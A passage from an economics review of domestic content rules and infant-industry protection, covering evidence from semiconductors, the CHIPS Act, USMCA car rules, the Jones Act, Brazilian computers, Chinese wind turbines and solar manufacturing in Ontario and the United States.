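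The estimate depends heavily on how newcomers price their wafers. When China began producing at 90 nanometres, its prices started well below those of Taiwan and Japan and then fell slowly. In the model, part of the low starting price comes from learning from the leaders. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that early subsidies could produce the same pattern. They reply that other latecomers also started with low prices, but they also report in their history of the industry that every successful latecomer had heavy state support early on, so the reply is not very convincing.

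*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) provides better support, though for a different product. It used quarterly shipments of memory chips by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, and found an average learning rate of 20 per cent. A firm learned about three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of a rival's. Because the data identify individual firms, the paper could also test whether firms learn more from domestic rivals than from foreign ones, which the foundry survey cannot show. It found that they learned equally from both. Japanese firms, which many Americans then believed had a special advantage, learned no faster than others.

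The studies differ on whether experience carries over from one product to the next. Irwin and Klenow found weak evidence that it does in two of seven generations of memory chips and none in the rest, while Goldberg and colleagues found a moderate effect for other chips. The answer matters to a government that hopes to reach the leading edge by making older chips first.

### What this means for content rules

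The infant-industry argument depends on learning that spills over to other domestic firms, because foundries already accept lower early profits to gain the learning they keep for themselves. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese wafers would have cost about 9 per cent more if TSMC and other Taiwanese foundries had ignored the value of experience when setting prices. If the learning spills over to firms everywhere, domestic buyers pay more for domestic chips while foreign foundries share the benefit. Irwin and Klenow wrote that a country subsidising its own firms "in part provides an international public good".

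Plain subsidies have this weakness too, but a content rule adds another. If knowledge spreads through foreign toolmakers and through customers that order from several foundries, a rule that keeps foreign tools out or buyers at home may block the channel a newcomer depends on most. A foundry that receives only a subsidy can still use both channels. No one has tested this directly, and the argument depends on a guess about how knowledge spreads.

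There are two good replies. First, some knowledge stays where it was gained. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that a firm loses part of what it has learned when it moves a new process to another plant. Second, foreign firms or governments can cut off access, which would leave a country with little more than its own experience. A government that expects a cutoff therefore has more reason to pay for production at home than one that expects trade to continue, and the costs above are part of what it would be insuring against.

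If many countries subsidise at once, spillovers could make all of them better off, because each country's output would lower the others' costs. Goldberg and colleagues plan to simulate such a subsidy race but had not published results by February 2026. The return on ship subsidies has been estimated at 18 per cent, but nobody has yet made a comparable estimate for chips.

### The CHIPS Act so far

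The best evidence on the US CHIPS Act concerns jobs. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) compares counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries, and estimates 110 extra chip jobs per county across 149 counties. It also compares counties that had fabrication plants with counties that had only other chip facilities, and estimates 180 extra jobs per county across 83 counties. Both estimates imply about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in total, an increase of around 12 per cent in those counties. Construction and other related work adds another 15,000 to 30,000. The industry's main association had forecast 42,000 new jobs in the industry itself.

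Hiring picked up around June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the CHIPS Act, more than three years before the Commerce Department finalised the first major awards. Verhoogen told Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that the results show companies "aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway". That is plausible but not certain, because the chip shortage that helped the bill through Congress also gave plant owners in the same counties a reason to hire in 2021.

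The job gains may not have lasted either. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* puts national chip employment at 200,000 to 205,000 through 2024 and at about 190,000 by early 2025. That drop is nearly as large as the estimated direct gain, though employment might have fallen further without the act.

The effect on investment is harder to isolate. Spending on factory buildings across all US manufacturing, adjusted for inflation, rose from $70 billion a year in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion by mid-2024, but that total includes the battery and solar plants that the Inflation Reduction Act encouraged.

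Congress appropriated $52.7 billion, or more than $1 million for each of the 30,000 to 45,000 jobs. This figure is crude because it includes research money and leaves out the tax credit for chip plants. Many supporters also cared more about secure supply than about jobs, but Erten and colleagues don't measure how many chips the new plants make or at what cost.

The CHIPS Act attached many conditions to its grants, including local government support, childcare plans for large projects and a ten-year limit on certain dealings with China, but it did not require a minimum share of American inputs. It invited applications from makers of chip equipment and materials. By the time Erten and colleagues finished their study, the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion to projects under its main manufacturing programme and had finalised no awards under its programme for equipment and materials.

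## Surveys and trade records: the North American car rules since 2020

When Congress approved the USMCA, it required the US International Trade Commission (USITC), an independent fact-finding agency, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements, to report regularly on the effects of the agreement's car rules. The rules took effect in July 2020 and were fully phased in for most cars three years later. Besides the 75 per cent threshold and the wage requirement, a carmaker must buy at least 70 per cent of its steel and aluminium in the region. Seven "core parts", including the engine and transmission, must also qualify as regional.

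### What carmakers changed

USITC's *USMCA Automotive Rules of Origin* (2025) draws on a questionnaire sent to all 22 companies that build motor vehicles in the United States. The questions covered where the companies had bought steel, aluminium and core parts since 2018, why they had switched, and how each switch had affected the cost of a vehicle. All 22 replied, so the results don't depend on which firms chose to answer.

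Carmakers reported 68 sourcing switches that they attributed at least partly to the rules, 56 of them entirely. The switches affected 31 models that were on sale before the agreement, which made up 17 per cent of US sales in 2024. Steel accounted for 21 switches, engines for 19 and transmissions for 8. Most of the business moved from Japan or South Korea, and the United States and Mexico gained the most.

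Of the 68 switches, 37 raised production costs, 9 lowered them and 22 had no reported effect, though some firms in this last group did not disclose their costs. The affected models cost about $200 more to build on average. Carmakers could have made the nine cost-saving switches anyway, so those savings are hard to credit to the rules unless the rules led carmakers to consider suppliers they had overlooked.

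USITC put these costs, and the tariffs that carmakers paid instead of complying, into a simulation covering 341 vehicle models from 21 manufacturers. It then simulated 2024 without those costs or tariffs.

| US outcome in 2024 | Estimated effect of the rules |
|---|---|
| Jobs making parts | +5,387 |
| Jobs making steel | +2,463 |
| Jobs making vehicles | −302 |
| Revenue from parts | +$3.4 billion |
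| Revenue from vehicles | −$251 million |
| Vehicles built | −15,037 (0.1%) |
| Vehicles imported from Canada and Mexico | −37,591 (1%) |
| Vehicles imported from elsewhere | +14,314 (0.4%) |
| Average vehicle price | +$33 (0.1%) |

Parts makers gained and carmakers lost a little, as the theory of content rules predicts. Cars from outside the region also gained, because the rules raised the cost of some North American cars but not of cars built in countries such as Japan. At 2024 sales of about 16 million vehicles, American buyers paid roughly $530 million more a year, or about $70,000 for each of the roughly 7,500 extra jobs. Some of that money went to American producers and the Treasury, so the loss to the country was smaller.

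These estimates probably understate the long-run effect. Thirteen carmakers had extra time to comply, in most cases until 2025, under plans that covered a little under a quarter of the region's models. The battery switches they reported were for models not yet on sale in 2024. The simulation also assumes that the rules did not change which models were available, but the number of North American models on sale in the United States fell from 174 in 2019 to 163 in 2024, while the number from elsewhere rose from 180 to 187. Some carmakers said they had dropped models because of the cost of complying, though nobody has measured how many.

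### Complying or paying

Importers have to claim the duty-free rate to get it, so customs records show how often they do. The first two columns below come from USTR's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) and cover US imports from Canada and Mexico by value. Claims before July 2020 were under NAFTA.

| Year | Vehicles claiming the preference | Parts claiming the preference | Mexican vehicles that owed duty, by number (USITC) |
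|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 99.5% | 73.4% | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 97.4% | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| 2021 | 94.2% | 65.9% | 10.0% |
| 2022 | 92.2% | 64.0% | 12.6% |
| 2023 | 91.8% | 62.0% | 15.4% |
| 2024 | 92.6% | 62.1% | 10.0% |
| 2025 | 94.7% | 70.9% | n/a |

As the required share rose in yearly steps, more carmakers paid the tariff, as the comply-or-pay choice predicts. The mix of vehicles that owed duty also fits, since most were passenger cars, which face a tariff one-tenth of that on light trucks. In 2025, about 78 per cent of the vehicle imports that entered without the preference were passenger vehicles with mid-sized petrol engines. USTR concludes that the ordinary tariffs on cars and parts are too low to change where firms buy.

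USITC estimates that the rules raised the price of a car by $207 on average if its maker switched suppliers to comply, and by $726 if its maker paid duty, about the same as a 2.5 per cent tariff on a $29,000 car. The $207 figure covers only the carmakers that found switching worthwhile. The others would presumably have faced higher costs, which the survey could not record because they never switched.

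Head and colleagues had predicted that about a quarter of car lines would stop complying. The share of Mexican vehicles charged duty peaked well below that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because US import records leave out cars sold in the country where they were built, and some models still had extra time to comply. The share charged duty fell in 2024, before any new tariff, so some carmakers may have paid only until they found regional suppliers.

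### The 2025 tariffs as a test

In 2025 the United States raised the penalty for not meeting the rules. From April it charged an extra 25 per cent tariff on imported cars, but a Mexican or Canadian car that met the rules could owe it only on the non-American content. A $30,000 Mexican car with 35 per cent American content owes $4,875 if it qualifies and $8,250, including the ordinary tariff, if it doesn't. The penalty is $3,375, up from $750 before April. Parts faced the same 25 per cent tariff from May, but qualifying parts were exempt.

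Claims rose that year by 2 percentage points for vehicles and by nearly 9 for parts. Suppliers can't build many factories in eight months, so much of the rise for parts probably came from new claims on goods that already qualified. Seat parts, for example, normally enter duty-free, so importers had no reason to claim the preference. The Census Bureau also began counting claims on such goods in July 2025, which raised the figure. The preference share for parts is therefore a poor measure of compliance, especially before 2025. The share for vehicles is a better measure because all vehicles owe duty without the preference, but many of the extensions ended in the same year, which may have lowered it.

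Claims also rest on the importer's word until customs checks them. Between 2021 and 2025, US customs checked 961 claims for parts and used vehicles, worth $90 million in total, while importers claimed the preference on $70 billion of parts in 2025 alone. Customs rejected 24 per cent of the claims it checked because the content fell short, the documents were inadequate or the importer did not respond. It may have picked suspicious claims, so that rate can't be applied to unchecked claims.

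### Why American content fell in Mexican and Canadian cars

In 2017 the industry estimated that American parts made up more than 60 per cent of the parts in cars built in Mexico and 85 per cent in Canada. By 2024 its estimates of American content were 35 per cent for Mexico and 50 per cent for Canada. The two sets of figures may not be comparable, although USTR presents them as a marked decline. The 2017 estimates are shares of the parts in a car, while the 2024 estimates are described as shares of the vehicle's content, which could include assembly. If parts were 70 per cent of a car's value, an 85 per cent share of the parts would be about 60 per cent of the car's value.

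USTR also made its own calculation from international production tables and found a much smaller fall. That calculation covers all transport equipment that the United States imports from each country, not only cars.

| Share of value added | From Mexico, 2017 | From Mexico, 2024 | From Canada, 2017 | From Canada, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 23.9% |
| Exporting country | 50.9% | 57.2% | 49.5% | 52.7% |
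| China | 4.5% | 7.1% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

The combined American and Mexican share of the value of imports from Mexico rose slightly, from 74.0 to 75.5 per cent. The car rules count Mexican parts as regional, so a Mexican plant can replace an American supplier with a Mexican one without reducing the content that counts towards the 75 per cent threshold. The high-wage content requirement discourages this switch, but it covers less than half of a vehicle's value.

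Mexican imports of American car parts grew from $27.1 billion in 2019 to $31.6 billion in 2024, or 17 per cent. Mexico's imports of car parts from all countries grew by about 31 per cent, so the American share fell from 61 to 54 per cent.

American parts production rose by 12 per cent, from $311.8 billion in 2019 to $349 billion in 2024, but consumer prices rose by more than 20 per cent. The rules account for about $3.4 billion of the 2024 figure, or 1 per cent. A gain that small is consistent with the fall in domestic producers' share of American parts sales, from 68.4 to 66.5 per cent.

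A dispute over how to count content may weaken the rules further. The agreement lets a carmaker average its core parts and treat them all as regional if together they reach 75 per cent. Suppose a $30,000 car has $12,000 of core parts, of which $9,000 is regional. Mexico and Canada say the full $12,000 then counts towards the threshold for the car. On that reading, the rest of the car needs only $10,500 of regional value to bring the total to $22,500, or 75 per cent, although the true share is 65 per cent. The United States argued that the averaging applies only to the core-parts test, but a dispute panel rejected that argument in January 2023. The governments had not settled the matter by July 2026. USTR estimates that the Mexican and Canadian method allows 10 to 20 per cent less North American content per vehicle.

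### Investment, the pandemic and electric cars

According to USTR, carmakers and suppliers have announced more than $346 billion of American investment since late 2018 "to localize production to meet the USMCA's automotive rules of origin". Its breakdown suggests other policies mattered more than those rules. Electric vehicles and their parts account for $247 billion, or 71 per cent, and firms announced $153 billion of that in 2022 and 2023, around the start of the Inflation Reduction Act's credits. Industry groups told the agency in 2024 that the act had in some ways "eclipsed" the USMCA as an incentive. In 2025, the year of the new tariffs, carmakers announced $27 billion for American plants unrelated to electric vehicles, about half of their eight-year total for such plants. All these figures count announced investments, which firms can cancel.

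According to the survey, the rules play a modest part in such decisions. Only about half of the carmakers considered them when choosing suppliers for new models, and nearly all of those said the rules were just one factor. In USITC's simulation, the effect on American capital spending in 2024 is about $79 million. That is probably too low, because the simulation covers only switches on models already for sale and would miss a factory built for a later model.

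The pandemic makes before-and-after comparisons of production misleading. American output of cars and light trucks fell from 10.5 million in 2019 to 8.6 million in 2020 and was still only 10.1 million in 2024. The USITC attributes about 15,000 vehicles of the shortfall to the rules. Its 2023 report found that the pandemic and the chip shortage had probably affected the industry more than the rules had. By 2025 it still thought that outside factors together had mattered more than the rules, but no longer that any single one clearly had.

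### Regional cars, imported chips

The chip shortage also showed that a high content share does little to protect production. The industry estimated that the United States lost production of 1.52 million vehicles in 2021 because of the shortage, when regional content was already well above half in most North American cars. Several carmakers cut production again in October 2025, after China blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of basic chips that the Dutch government had taken control of. Such chips make up so little of a car's value that a carmaker can buy all of them from outside North America and still reach 75 per cent regional content.

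Carmakers reported little gain in resilience from the switches they made. At least half told USITC that the changes had not affected their ability to keep building cars during a disruption, and about one in eleven said concentrating suppliers in North America had made them more vulnerable to disruptions there. When regional suppliers could not produce enough, some carmakers had to buy from outside the region to keep their plants running.

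### The 2026 review

The three governments were due to review the agreement on 1 July 2026. Each had to say whether it wanted a 16-year extension. Unless all three agreed, the agreement would face yearly reviews and lapse in 2036. USTR published its report that day, so the report covers US aims for the review but not what the governments agreed. The United States wanted higher American and regional content, incentives to make semiconductors and other electronics in the region, a resolution of the core-parts dispute, and simpler paperwork for small suppliers. Carmakers asked for gradual changes.

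Raising the threshold without raising the 2.5 per cent penalty would probably lead more carmakers to pay it. The 25 per cent tariff is a much stronger incentive, but the United States weakened it by agreeing to a 15 per cent tariff on cars from Japan, South Korea and the European Union, with no North American content required. A qualifying Mexican car needs more than 40 per cent US content to pay less than 15 per cent. At the industry's estimate of 35 per cent US content, the tariff would be 16.25 per cent. A carmaker could therefore meet the North American rules and still pay a higher tariff than on a car imported from Japan.

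## National histories: ships, computers, wind turbines and solar panels

The North American car rules are too recent to show what happens when protection lasts for generations, or what survives when it ends. National histories cover both, but most of them provide no way to tell what would have happened without the rule.

### Ships: the Jones Act since 1920

The Jones Act reserves cargo between US ports for ships built, owned and crewed by Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Commercial Shipbuilding in a Global Context* (2023), a ship counts as American-built if a US yard assembled it, even if major parts such as the engine were imported. Shipowners cannot pay a tariff or fee to bring a foreign ship into the trade.

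The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress as a whole, puts US ship prices at four or more times the world price. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants Congress to repeal the law, cites an estimate of at least $240 million for a US-built medium-range tanker, against $51 million abroad. Spread over a tanker's nominal service life of 20 years, the extra $189 million comes to about $26,000 a day before interest. Three container ships now under construction in Philadelphia cost more than $335 million each, against at most $75 million each from a foreign yard.

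At those prices, owners order very few ships from US yards. US yards built about 5 per cent of the world's tonnage in the 1970s, or 15 to 25 ships a year. Output fell to around five ships a year in the 1980s and has stayed there. At the end of 2022, US yards had five large ocean-going ships on order and Chinese yards had 1,794. According to Cato's reading of United Nations data, the United States delivered 0.03 per cent of the world's tonnage in 2025 and ranked 19th.

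The Jones Act did not change in the 1980s, so it can't explain the fall. The government had been paying yards the difference between American and foreign prices, and some observers blame the end of that subsidy. World demand for ships was also weak then. The captive domestic market that remained has supported the construction of about five large ships a year, which is a fair estimate of what the rule achieves without a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Act probably accounts for all US construction of commercial ships. The building requirement doesn't apply to international trade, and none of the US-flagged ships in that trade came from an American yard.

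The captive market is small partly because customers have found ways around it. Large Jones Act ships mostly serve Hawaii, Alaska and Puerto Rico, which are hard or impossible to supply by truck or pipeline, and carry fuel from the Gulf Coast to Florida. Elsewhere, companies use seagoing barges, which are slower but cheaper to build and crew. The rule also leads some American buyers to import a product on a foreign ship instead of buying it from another part of the United States.

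Owners also keep old ships. The carrier Pasha Hawaii sent two container ships built in 1980 to China for new engines, and one tanker company plans to run its ships until they are 40.

Defenders of the law reply that tonnage is the wrong measure because it leaves out naval ships and much of what American yards build, such as tugs, barges and workboats. They have a point. *Commercial Shipbuilding* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 145 private yards that build vessels and more than 300 that repair them, and more than 40,000 US-flagged vessels worked in domestic trade in 2022. GAO's *Commercial Shipbuilding* (2026) describes some new investment that the law has drawn in, for instance in vessels for offshore wind farms. But only about 25 yards could build medium or large ships in 2021, and those are the ships the armed forces need to carry cargo overseas.

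The war with Iran tested the Jones Act in the sort of emergency it was written for. On 17 March 2026, less than three weeks after the first strikes, the US government suspended the law for hundreds of energy and farm commodities at the request of the Department of Defense (Lewis, *The Jones Act Waiver of 2026*, 2026). The waiver was meant to last 60 days. In August the president extended it by 90 days but, after shipbuilders objected, required a review of each voyage. By then it was the longest suspension in the law's history (MarineLink, *Trump’s Revised Jones Act Waiver Gets Mixed Reception*, 2026). He extended it again in November, when foreign-flagged ships had moved 90 million barrels between US ports (Prior, *90 Million Barrels Later, Trump Locks In Record Jones Act Waiver Extension*, 2026).

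The waiver suggests that, after a century of protection, the fleet could not move enough fuel around the country at a price the government would accept. It is weak evidence about how well the fleet could supply troops overseas.

Efforts to revive American shipbuilding now rely mostly on South Korean companies. Hanwha bought the Philadelphia yard in 2024 for $100 million, and in November 2026 it began building the first of four tankers due in 2029 and 2030. No American yard had started a tanker of that type in nearly a decade (Schuler 2026, *Hanwha Philly Shipyard Begins Construction of First of Four Jones Act Tankers*). The customer is Hanwha's own shipping arm, so the order is weak evidence that independent owners will pay American prices. HD Hyundai and the construction firm Kiewit plan a new yard on the Gulf of Mexico that would be fully running by 2029 and employ up to 3,000 people. The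 plan is part of a $150 billion commitment to American shipbuilding that South Korea offered during tariff negotiations (Schuler 2026, *HD Hyundai–Kiewit Shipyard Plan Signals New Phase*).

Congress may add money for shipbuilding. The House has put parts of the SHIPS for America Act into its annual defence bill, and 119 lawmakers asked in October for the final version to keep them (Schuler (2026), in *More Than 100 Lawmakers Push to Include SHIPS for America Act*). Existing aid is small and poorly measured. The federal loan programme guaranteed two loans in five years, and GAO found that the agency in charge had set no measurable goals for any of its four programmes.

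### Computers: Brazil's reserved market, 1977 to 1992

In 1977 Brazil's military government began reserving the country's small-computer market for Brazilian firms. IBM could still make mainframes in Brazil, but no foreign company could make microcomputers there. Brazilian computer makers also had to buy components such as transistors, capacitors and picture tubes from domestic suppliers. A 1984 law set the market reserve to expire in 1992.

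Brazil did develop a microcomputer industry. It made 614 machines in 1980 and 183,000 in 1986, nearly all copies of American designs. Ten firms supplied about 80 per cent of legal sales, and they exported nothing.

To judge how good the computers were, Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, collected the price lists that a São Paulo newspaper printed between October 1984 and July 1992, which covered 513 models. A simple average of the prices would be misleading, because a typical computer of 1990 could do far more than one of 1984. They therefore estimated how much buyers paid for each feature:

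log of price = constant + a × (log of memory) + b × (log of disk capacity) + … + effect of the quarter + effect of the model's age

The estimate of a is 0.36, so doubling a computer's memory raised its price by about 28 per cent (2^0.36 ≈ 1.28). The quarterly effects, which control for features and age, measure how the price of an unchanged machine moved over time. That price fell by 4.6 per cent a quarter in dollars between 1984 and 1990, or about 17 per cent a year, so protected firms were improving quickly.

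Brazilian firms had started a long way behind, though, and American firms were improving too. Luzio and Greenstein took the average Brazilian computer of 1984 and priced it with a similar equation that other economists had fitted to American data. It would have cost 53 per cent as much in the United States, so the Brazilian price was 87 per cent higher. They measured the lag by finding when Americans had paid the same price for the same performance. Brazil in 1985 matched the United States of mid-1981, and by 1990 it was more than five years behind.

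These figures are rough. The working paper's summary gives a premium of 70 to 100 per cent throughout, but its yearly ratios imply that it fell from 87 per cent in 1984 to 27 per cent in 1988. The comparison also uses Brazil's official exchange rate, which the government froze for parts of 1986 and 1989.

The loss to users depends on the same ratios. If k is the share of the price that buyers would have saved by importing, and a 1 per cent price cut raises purchases by 1.5 per cent, then approximately

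loss to users = k × spending × (1 + 0.75k)

In 1984 k was 0.466 and legal sales were $126.5 million, so users lost about $80 million. Over 1984 to 1988 the loss was $716 million, a third of what buyers spent. The published version, *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995), lowers the loss to nearly 20 per cent of spending. Part of the loss was a transfer to Brazilian computer makers, so the country lost less than users did. Neither estimate includes the harm to industries that needed good computers to compete, such as carmakers with computer-controlled machine tools.

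Expensive parts made the problem worse. Protected suppliers charged two to five times the international price for basic components, so a rule that helped one Brazilian industry raised costs for another that the government was also trying to build.

Large companies and public bodies had to put up with this because inspectors could easily raid them. Individuals bought smuggled machines, which one estimate put at 65 per cent of the market by 1991.

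Fernando Collor became president in 1990 after promising to dismantle the policy, and buyers stopped ordering Brazilian machines while they waited for imports. Prices then fell by 15 per cent a quarter in dollars, but by only 6.6 to 9.4 per cent a quarter in inflation-adjusted Brazilian currency. Firms closed their weakest product lines, and several firms declined sharply. Many engineers lost their jobs, and most of those who stayed ended up working in sales for joint ventures with foreign companies.

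### Wind turbines: China's 70 per cent rule, 2005 to 2009

China's rule for wind turbines is the usual counterexample. From July 2005, a wind farm could be built only if at least 70 per cent of its equipment, by value, came from China. The country's wind capacity then roughly doubled every year, from about 1.3 gigawatts at the end of 2005 to about 26 at the end of 2009. Chinese manufacturers supplied about a quarter of the market in 2004 and more than four fifths in 2009. The government dropped the rule at the end of 2009, after American complaints, and Chinese firms kept their lead. By 2024 the four largest turbine makers in the world were Chinese, though they still sold most of their turbines at home.

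There is no clean estimate of the premium because the rule covered the whole market. It can't have been large for long, since Chinese turbines were soon selling for less than foreign ones.

The rule's contribution is hard to judge because foreign companies met it. It counted where a part was made, regardless of who owned the factory, so Vestas of Denmark, Gamesa of Spain and General Electric all built plants in China and trained local suppliers. Gamesa's turbines went well past 70 per cent Chinese content, yet its market share fell from about a third to a few per cent. Since Gamesa met the rule, the rule can't have pushed it out directly. It may have helped Chinese manufacturers indirectly, since the suppliers that foreign firms trained could also sell to them.

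At the same time, most of the buyers were state-owned power companies, as were some turbine makers, such as Sinovel. Chinese firms licensed designs from small German companies that had no large market of their own to protect. In 2008 the government began paying Chinese manufacturers for the first 50 large turbines of each new model, a subsidy it withdrew in 2011 after the United States challenged it at the WTO. China already had a large heavy-machinery industry that could make towers, castings and gearboxes.

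The growth of China's wind market probably mattered most. When an industry's output doubles every year, a newcomer can gain experience very fast. Dozens of firms entered and cut prices. The domestic content rule may have determined how quickly foreign firms moved their suppliers to China, but they had good reason to move them anyway, because towers and blades are expensive to ship.

China's rapid expansion of wind power caused problems. In February 2011 a fault at a wind base in Gansu province knocked nearly 600 turbines off the grid, partly because many of them could not stay connected through a brief drop in voltage. China also installed turbines faster than it built power lines to serve them, so a good part of the capacity stood idle at first.

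### Solar panels: Ontario, 2009 to 2014

Ontario tried a similar policy in a much smaller market. Its Green Energy Act of 2009 guaranteed producers of renewable power a fixed price for 20 years if their projects had enough Ontario content. Solar projects needed at least 40 or 50 per cent at first, depending on size, and 60 per cent from 2011. The price for small rooftop systems started at 80.2 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times the average cost of power in the province.

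The government measured content with a fixed schedule instead of invoices. For a large project with silicon panels, each step carried a set number of points if it took place in Ontario:

| Step carried out in Ontario | Points |
|---|---|
| Refining the silicon | 10 |
| Casting ingots and cutting wafers | 12 |
| Making the cells | 10 |
| Assembling the modules | 13 |
| Assembling the inverter | 9 |
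| Making the mounting system | 9 |
| Supplying wiring and electrical hardware | 10 |
| Labour and services | 27 |

The last five steps add up to 68 points, so a developer could pass the 60 per cent test with imported silicon, wafers and cells. Companies opened plants for modules, inverters and mounting systems, and the harder steps stayed abroad. Labour and services alone counted for 27 points, and developers would have bought most of those locally without any rule.

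Electricity users bore the cost. In 2015 the province's auditor general estimated that the guaranteed-price contracts would cost 9.2 billion Canadian dollars more over 20 years than contracts under the earlier system of competitive bidding. That figure mostly reflects generous prices for wind and solar power, so it doesn't measure the cost of the content rule. The extra cost of panels that met the rule never appeared separately, because the guaranteed price was high enough to cover it. The government had promised 50,000 jobs, but the auditor expected about 30,000 of them to be in construction and to last one to three years.

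Japan and the European Union challenged Ontario's rule at the WTO and won in 2012, and again on appeal in 2013. Ontario had argued that it was exempt because it was buying as a government. The Appellate Body rejected this because the government was buying electricity, while the rule discriminated against foreign generating equipment. Ontario cut the required percentages in 2013 and abolished them in 2014. It also stopped offering guaranteed prices to large new projects, so factories lost the rule's protection and much of their market at about the same time.

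Many of the plants closed. In 2017 Siemens shut its Ontario wind turbine blade factory, which a parallel content rule had helped attract. Two solar module makers, Silfab and Heliene, survived by selling to the United States, and both later opened factories there. Ontario's rule created lasting firms, but some of their growth took place in the United States.

### Solar panels: the United States since 2022

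The Inflation Reduction Act, which drew such firms south, gives a bonus to projects with American content, but it works mainly by paying manufacturers for what they produce in the country: 7 cents per watt of modules, 4 cents per watt of cells, $12 per square metre of wafers and $3 per kilogram of polysilicon. A square metre of wafer yields about 250 watts and a watt takes roughly 2 grams of polysilicon, so the payments for a module made entirely in the United States add up to about 16 cents per watt. Chinese factories were selling finished modules for around 10 cents per watt in 2024 and 2025. The payments shrink from 2030 and end after 2032.

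Solar module manufacturing responded first. *Mapping the gaps in the US solar supply chain* (Willis, 2026) puts current US module capacity at 77.3 gigawatts a year, enough to cover domestic demand, and output at 51.5 gigawatts. Those totals include thin-film modules, which are made without the silicon steps. Silicon modules account for 61 gigawatts of the capacity and 37.5 of the output, so their factories run at about 61 per cent of capacity, compared with about 86 per cent for thin-film factories.

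The chain gets thinner further up:

| Step | US capacity under construction, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Modules | 41.4 GW |
| Cells | 55.9 GW |
| Wafers | 13.3 GW |
| Polysilicon and ingots | 22.1 GW |

These figures come from *Which announcements are becoming reality in the US PV manufacturing boom?* (Willis, 2026) and leave out plants that already operate and projects the researchers did not find credible. Even if every plant opens, the new wafer factories could supply less than a quarter of the new cell factories. A forecast for 2027 is only slightly better, with just over 10 gigawatts of wafers for more than 30 gigawatts of cells. *Wafers lag in 2027 US solar supply chain forecast* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that only two companies, Corning and Qcells, have wafer plants running or planned for 2026.

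The wafer payment is worth about 5 cents per watt, more than the cell payment, so a low subsidy rate is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The order in which plants are built may matter more, because companies don't build wafer plants until there are cell plants to buy the wafers, and American cell plants are themselves new. In the summer of 2026 the government put tariffs on imported polysilicon, but these may do little for US wafer capacity (Norman 2026, *Section 232 may offer 'limited prospects' for US solar wafer capacity*).

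Later plants also face a weaker market. The factories still have their subsidy, but in 2025 Congress ended the tax credit for most solar farms that start construction after 4 July 2026 and aren't running by the end of 2027. A manufacturers' group was already reporting a shortage of demand in July (Norman 2026, *‘I can’t help but be optimistic’*).

In four years the United States has gotten about as far as India in solar manufacturing, with plenty of module assembly but a shortage of wafers. The United States has subsidized every step, while India relied more on tariffs and content rules, which suggests that upstream steps such as wafer production are slow to build under either policy.

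### Comparing the five

| Case | Market | Starting point | Competition at home | Exports | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ships | About five large ships a year | Once a leader, now four or more times the world price | Two yards build most large ships | None for decades | None |
| Brazilian computers | 183,000 legal machines in 1986 | Copies of US designs, three to five years behind | Ten main firms | None | 1992, set in law |
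| Chinese wind turbines | Doubled yearly, to 26 GW in total by 2009 | Licensed German designs | Dozens of firms, and foreign-owned plants | Very few | None announced, ended after four years |
| Ontario solar | One province | Assembly from imported cells | Several assemblers | Few until the rule ended | None announced, ended by a WTO ruling |
| US solar | 40 to 50 GW a year | Ahead in thin film, far behind China in silicon | Many module makers, two wafer makers | Few | Payments end after 2032 |

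Market size is the main difference between the Chinese case and the others. Ontario's own demand could not keep several factories busy, and the Jones Act market is too small for any yard to repeat a design many times. The Congressional Research Service blames the lack of exports for the yards' failure to reach an efficient scale. But a large market is not enough. The United States has one, and its solar wafer production still lags.

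Whether a country can close its gap with the technological frontier matters more than the size of the gap. Brazilian computers improved by about 17 per cent a year but still fell further behind, because the frontier was moving at least as fast. No one in the 1980s would license Brazil the technology to keep pace with Intel. Wind turbines changed more slowly, and a Chinese firm could buy a recent design from a German company.

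Exports are often used to test whether protected firms are becoming competitive, and they clearly mattered for China's shipyards. But they can't explain China's success in wind turbines, because its turbine makers exported almost nothing while the content rule was in force. Competition at home seems to have pushed those firms to become competitive instead, since dozens of them were bidding against each other and against foreign-owned factories. Brazil's computer industry had ten main firms and no foreign ones, and prices fell faster once imports became a threat.

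The evidence on whether end dates help is unclear. The Jones Act has no end date and has the worst results, but Brazil set one in law and its industry still was not ready. China announced no date, and its firms were ready when the rule ended. A deadline is useful only if firms believe it and can meet it. Brazilian firms changed their behaviour when a president promised to enforce the end of protection.

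### How the choice of cases can mislead

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the five characteristics in the table. Any one of several characteristics could explain why China did better. Each case also involved several policies, and the content rule may have been a minor part of China's.

The larger danger is that cases become famous because of how they turned out. Suppose 100 governments adopt a content rule and 100 similar ones don't, and ten in each group end up with a strong industry. The rule has had no effect. Someone who studies only the ten strong industries that had a rule will find a plausible success story for each, while someone who studies abandoned factories will find 90 governments whose rules disappointed. Neither can tell whether the rule made a difference without looking at the 100 governments that didn't adopt one.

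Ing and Grossman cite numerous accounts of content rules that backfired, and attribute the failures to poor management, missing skills or unavailable inputs. *The role of local content policies in manufacturing and mining* (Weiss 2016), written for the UN's industrial development agency, concludes that the rules can work if they are well designed, focused, transparent and suited to the country. That may be true, but it is hard to test if observers decide which rules were well designed after seeing the results. China's 70 per cent rule looks well designed now, but on paper it was blunter than Ontario's, which had separate points for every step.

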